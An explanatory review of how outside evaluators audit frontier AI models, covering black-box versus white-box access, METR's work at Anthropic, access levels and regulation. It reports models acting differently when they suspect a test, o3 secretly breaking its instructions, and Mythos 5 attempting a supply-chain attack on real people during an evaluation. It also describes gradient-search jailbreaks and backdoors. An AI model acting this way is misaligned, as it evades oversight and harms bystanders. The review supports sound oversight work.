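Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss serious faults. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Those guesses can easily miss backdoors (hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off) and unusual jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The auditor also can't test the model separately from the filters around it. Asking the model why it gave an answer doesn't help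 much, because models' explanations often don't match how they reached their decisions. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

An auditor with the weights has better tools. The auditor can use the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, to search for text that makes the model misbehave. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open-weight model and then trying the result on the closed one. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to look for harmful abilities that safety training may only have hidden, since a small number of further training examples can bring them back.

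Access to activations can also help an auditor check whether a model tells conservative and liberal users what each group wants to hear. An auditor who can only query the model is limited to comparing its answers, but one with access to its activations can train a probe on them to predict whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no probe succeeds, the model probably lacks the information it would need to treat the two groups differently. That is stronger evidence than finding no differences in the answers, although a probe can also fail because it is too simple.

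*Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on the blog mathbabe, is a reply by Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms. She accepts several of these limitations but denies that they matter. She thinks an audit has to decide whether something is going wrong and that engineers should find out where. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would, she argues, have a conflict of interest. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she doesn't care how it reasons. She also denies that her audits are guesswork, because they use all the historical data she can get and so show how the system treated real people.

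For a system that has been deciding on loans for years, this is a strong answer. The records cover the people its decisions affect, and unfair treatment common enough to harm a group will show up in them. But an unreleased chatbot has no such records, and an auditor worried about a rare catastrophe can't wait for them. O'Neil's audits also use more than queries, because the companies give her their records, which is close to what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access.

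*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a position between the two. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. It supports black-box tests partly on the grounds that their results reflect how the system would behave in practice, an assumption that looks much less safe in 2026.

### Which claims queries can support

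Evaluators don't need a model's weights to show that a behaviour occurs, because a single incident is enough. For example, in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, was running a cybersecurity evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on. The targets were real people who had nothing to do with the test.

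Evaluators can also use queries to estimate how often a model behaves in a certain way, as long as they say which inputs the estimate applies to. If a model gives harmful answers to 30 of 1,000 randomly drawn questions, its rate of harmful answers to questions of that kind is 3 per cent, give or take about one point.

It is much harder to show that a behaviour is absent. Suppose none of $n$ random questions produces a harmful answer. The highest true rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result, at 95 per cent confidence, is given by

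$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 clean answers, the true rate of harmful answers could still be one in a thousand. On a service that handles 10 million such requests a day, that would mean 10,000 harmful answers a day. To rule out any rate above one in a million, the evaluator needs 3 million clean answers. Collecting them would cost about $250,000 at 8.4 cents each, the price in the small research group's budget, and would take three weeks non-stop at 100 requests a minute.

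The formula also assumes that users ask the same kind of questions as the evaluator. A backdoor triggered only by one particular ten-word phrase would almost certainly go undetected in 3 million random questions. Casper and colleagues conclude that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. They hope that understanding a model's internal computations will allow stronger assurances, but acknowledge that nobody has yet done this thoroughly for large models.

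Querying a model is least useful for finding out why it behaves as it does. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation from the incident in simulation and examined the model's behaviour and reasoning. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

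Experiments like these can show which circumstances trigger a behaviour, but not whether the reasons a model writes down are the ones that drove it. There is good reason to doubt those written reasons when a model contradicts itself about harming people. AISI and Anthropic also disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The two explanations are improved training and greater awareness of being tested, and good behaviour in a test is consistent with both.

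### Models that consider whether they are in a test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues for more access because models may recognise a test and behave differently in one. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants evaluators to assume that every model may do this.

Its best evidence comes from a project with OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers edited o3's written reasoning while it worked and measured how often it secretly broke its instructions. Removing passages in which o3 speculated about being tested raised the rate from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In another experiment, inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Suspecting a test therefore made o3 break its instructions less often, so an ordinary evaluation would have made it look better than it was. These experiments required rewriting o3's reasoning, which ordinary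 black-box access doesn't allow.

An evaluator who can only read a model's reasoning will also miss some of its suspicion that it is being tested. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of this suspicion in the written reasoning 0.8 per cent of the time and in the activations 6.5 per cent of the time. When Anthropic made two models less aware of tests by suppressing the relevant internal signals, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

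More recent models are much more likely to consider that they might be in an evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it considers that it might be being tested and misbehaves in, say, 1 per cent of other cases. If it considers this in 96 per cent of test cases, it will misbehave in only 0.04 per cent of them. A test with 1,000 cases would then miss the misbehaviour entirely about two times out of three. If the model never suspected a test in ordinary use, it would misbehave there 25 times as often as in the evaluation. AISI's figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, since a model can consider that it might be being tested without changing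 what it does.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic examined transcripts of Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal states. An AI judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or higher is supposed to mean that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The score was 6 or higher in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Outsiders also can't check the judge's scores against human ratings without the internal readings.

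Apollo Research asks for access to the model's full written reasoning and activations, to fine-tuning, and to versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a developer can make its model less aware of tests, outside evaluators should be able to as well. They should get whatever the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it. Apollo Research stands to benefit from wider access, but the o3 experiment supports its main point, and nobody could have run that experiment through the public service.

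### What evaluators got in practice

Leading developers let selected outsiders test models before release. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Everyone else has to wait for the release and test the public service, with its ordinary rate limits and safeguards.

Charnock and colleagues point out that rate limits may leave too few answers for a reliable result, and that safeguards hide what a model can do. Suppose a model could answer 40 of 100 dangerous questions, but its filters block 38 of those answers. The evaluator counts only two, although anyone who later gets around the filters can get all 40. Evaluators therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse, and for a way to switch the filters off. OpenAI and Anthropic have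 given AISI and its US counterpart several versions of their safeguards to attack, and details of how the safeguards work.

Early access is often short. In 2025, outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time they can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. The developer may also change the model before releasing it, so a result may not apply to the public version.

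METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, publishes the terms of its work in unusual detail. For its September report on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through Anthropic's interface and could see the model's reasoning. It ran only a few tests of its own. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

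A report based on so much of the developer's own data can't be an independent check on those data, but it is probably a better assessment than METR could have produced with ten days of queries. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version, so readers can't tell which sentences changed.

When evaluators review a developer's written safety case, they check an argument instead of a model. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. METR saw five passages that the public version left out and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

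In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a staff survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions. The report also relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published, and METR notes in an updated version of its review that it didn't assess whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. Three months later, METR got much deeper access to Anthropic, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship.

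The table lists some of METR's recent work at the two companies.

| Date | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents | One person for three weeks |
| March 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Redacted passages and answers to questions |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Ten business days of queries, plus internal test results |
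| October 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents | Two people for three weeks, one of them from Redwood Research |
| August to October 2026 | Speed of AI progress at Anthropic | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data |

METR says both monitoring exercises found new vulnerabilities. An outsider with only the agent's weights could not have run these exercises, because they tested the systems meant to catch a misbehaving agent.

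### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The last item in the table is the best-documented case of deep access. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which it could not learn from any set of prompts. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

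On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and a place to work. 春夏冬 (2026) adds in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

In findings published on November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that earlier rate. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

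The public evidence for the doubling is an index that combines many benchmark results. On this index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A reader with only these numbers could believe either that progress has doubled or that it has barely accelerated.

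METR had more information, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

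Anthropic couldn't suppress METR's conclusion, but it could prevent anyone else from checking it. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain about what the evidence showed overall. Another expert might therefore have reached a different figure from the same documents, but no other outsider can test this.

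A second review from the same day shows more clearly what this access achieved. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. METR also read the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in that version was just below 2 and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

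Anthropic's private estimate was 1.97, just under the factor of 2 that mattered for its safety policy. That difference is trivial as a measurement, but someone who had read only the public report could not have known the estimate was so close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but also finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

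### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

Terms such as "independent evaluation" cover everything from a week of queries to eleven weeks inside the company. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, each adding to the one before, to make such differences easier to describe.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, full written reasoning, helpful-only version, earlier training versions, filters that can be switched off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities, control of sampling, filter responses | Activations, gradients, any kind of fine-tuning, full access to the filters |
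| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, how well safeguards work | How the developer ran its tests, settings used in deployment | Detailed contents of the training data, full test reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

They consider Level 1 suitable for minor updates and low-risk models, Level 2 for large jumps in ability, and Level 3 for cases where the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation's result. They think developers could already offer Level 2 safely. As of January, they knew of no closed model whose developer had given outside evaluators white-box access.

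Real arrangements don't match a single access level. For Mythos 5.1, METR had about half the minimum time for Level 1, but far more detailed test results than that level requires. Its later work at Anthropic used data on staff numbers and computing, which the levels don't cover because Charnock and colleagues designed them for tests of dangerous abilities. The framework allows model access, information and time to be at different levels within one evaluation, so a report should state the level of each.

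The levels are also an attempt to interpret the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers who sign the Code have to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but the Code doesn't specify what that means for each model. It refers to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to Levels 1, 2 and 3.

The Code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. For monitoring after release, it also calls for outsiders to have the model's written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. It includes access to activations, gradients and logits only "as appropriate", and Apollo Research reads that passage as applying to a developer's own evaluators. Apollo wants official guidelines to make such access standard for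 outsiders too. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the text leaves room for disagreement. Neither account describes a general right to a model's weights.

### Why developers limit access, and proposals for making it safer

Developers worry mainly about theft. Someone could copy a model's weights, and even partial access, such as log-probabilities, can leak trade secrets. An evaluator who finds a way round a model's safeguards has something criminals would want, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators often work for several competing companies and might carry ideas from one to another. Long evaluations also take up employees' time and can delay a release.

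The security worry is realistic. METR had two notable incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers methodically probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes the precautions METR already takes with unreleased models. Only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's answers, and staff refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even in private conversation.

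Casper and colleagues suggest ways to give outsiders white-box tools without handing over the weights. A developer could build an interface through which evaluators run their own analyses on the model while the weights stay on its servers. Evaluators could also develop their tests on a mock model and send them to the developer to run on the real one, which protects the weights but shows the developer the tests in advance. Or they could work on the developer's premises, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites.

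Financial auditors routinely see confidential information, under contracts and laws that punish leaks. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set out which kinds of access create which risks. Their report came out of three workshops and draws on 39 experts, including people from AI companies, and Google supported it. They name seven risks:

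- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- manipulation of the model
- ways round its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended.

Hurel and colleagues rate these risks for six types of access, from ordinary queries to model internals, training data and the computers used. For each risk, they suggest technical, procedural or contractual protections and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible. The protections follow familiar principles from computer security, which are to give people only the access they need, for a limited time, and to plan for a break-in. They also want the field to agree on names for levels of access, set common security standards and update both as threats change.

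These ratings are experts' judgements about what could go wrong, not counts of past leaks. They are more useful for deciding how to protect a given kind of access than for deciding whether to grant it. The report doesn't consider access by regulators or police, who may have legal powers that a private evaluator lacks.

### Protection for researchers without an invitation

All these arrangements require an invitation. A researcher without one works under the vendor's ordinary terms, which commonly forbid attempts to bypass safeguards. Testing whether a safeguard works may therefore break those terms, and the vendor can close the researcher's account or threaten legal action.

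In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they study the companies' models in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting what they find. To stop criminals from claiming the same protection, a university or another trusted body could check who qualifies, or the company could offer a transparent appeal.

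This would help people who test released models by querying them, including those whose findings a company might dislike. But a company's promise can't bind a prosecutor, and it doesn't give evaluators log-probabilities, activations or an early version of a model.

### What laws and commitments require

Several governments have recently adopted rules on safety at leading AI companies, but only some of them involve outside evaluators.

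| Measure | What it requires | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Published safety frameworks, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No annual audit |
| Illinois's SB 315, in effect from the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 | Yes, every year |
| White House commitments, with dates announced on December 3, 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by December 31, 2026 | Yes, but voluntary |

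The New York law applies these duties to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. The law lets outsiders compare a company's published framework with its conduct, but it doesn't provide for inspections.

In "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's law as the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, so the law will not produce any evidence about today's models before then.

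Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to a much closer White House deadline, which requires them to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 but not to complete an audit by then ("Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may be in place a month before they have standards to audit against. Both dates are part of an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September, and its commitments are voluntary.

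As those three accounts describe them, none of these requirements guarantees an outside evaluator access to a model's weights. An annual audit could consist of checking documents and interviewing staff. That might be the right way to find out whether a company follows its own safety framework, but it wouldn't show what a model can do without its safeguards.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making access compulsory. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission has been able to use this power since August 2, 2026, and it can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. An outside group that the Commission hasn't appointed still needs the developer's permission.
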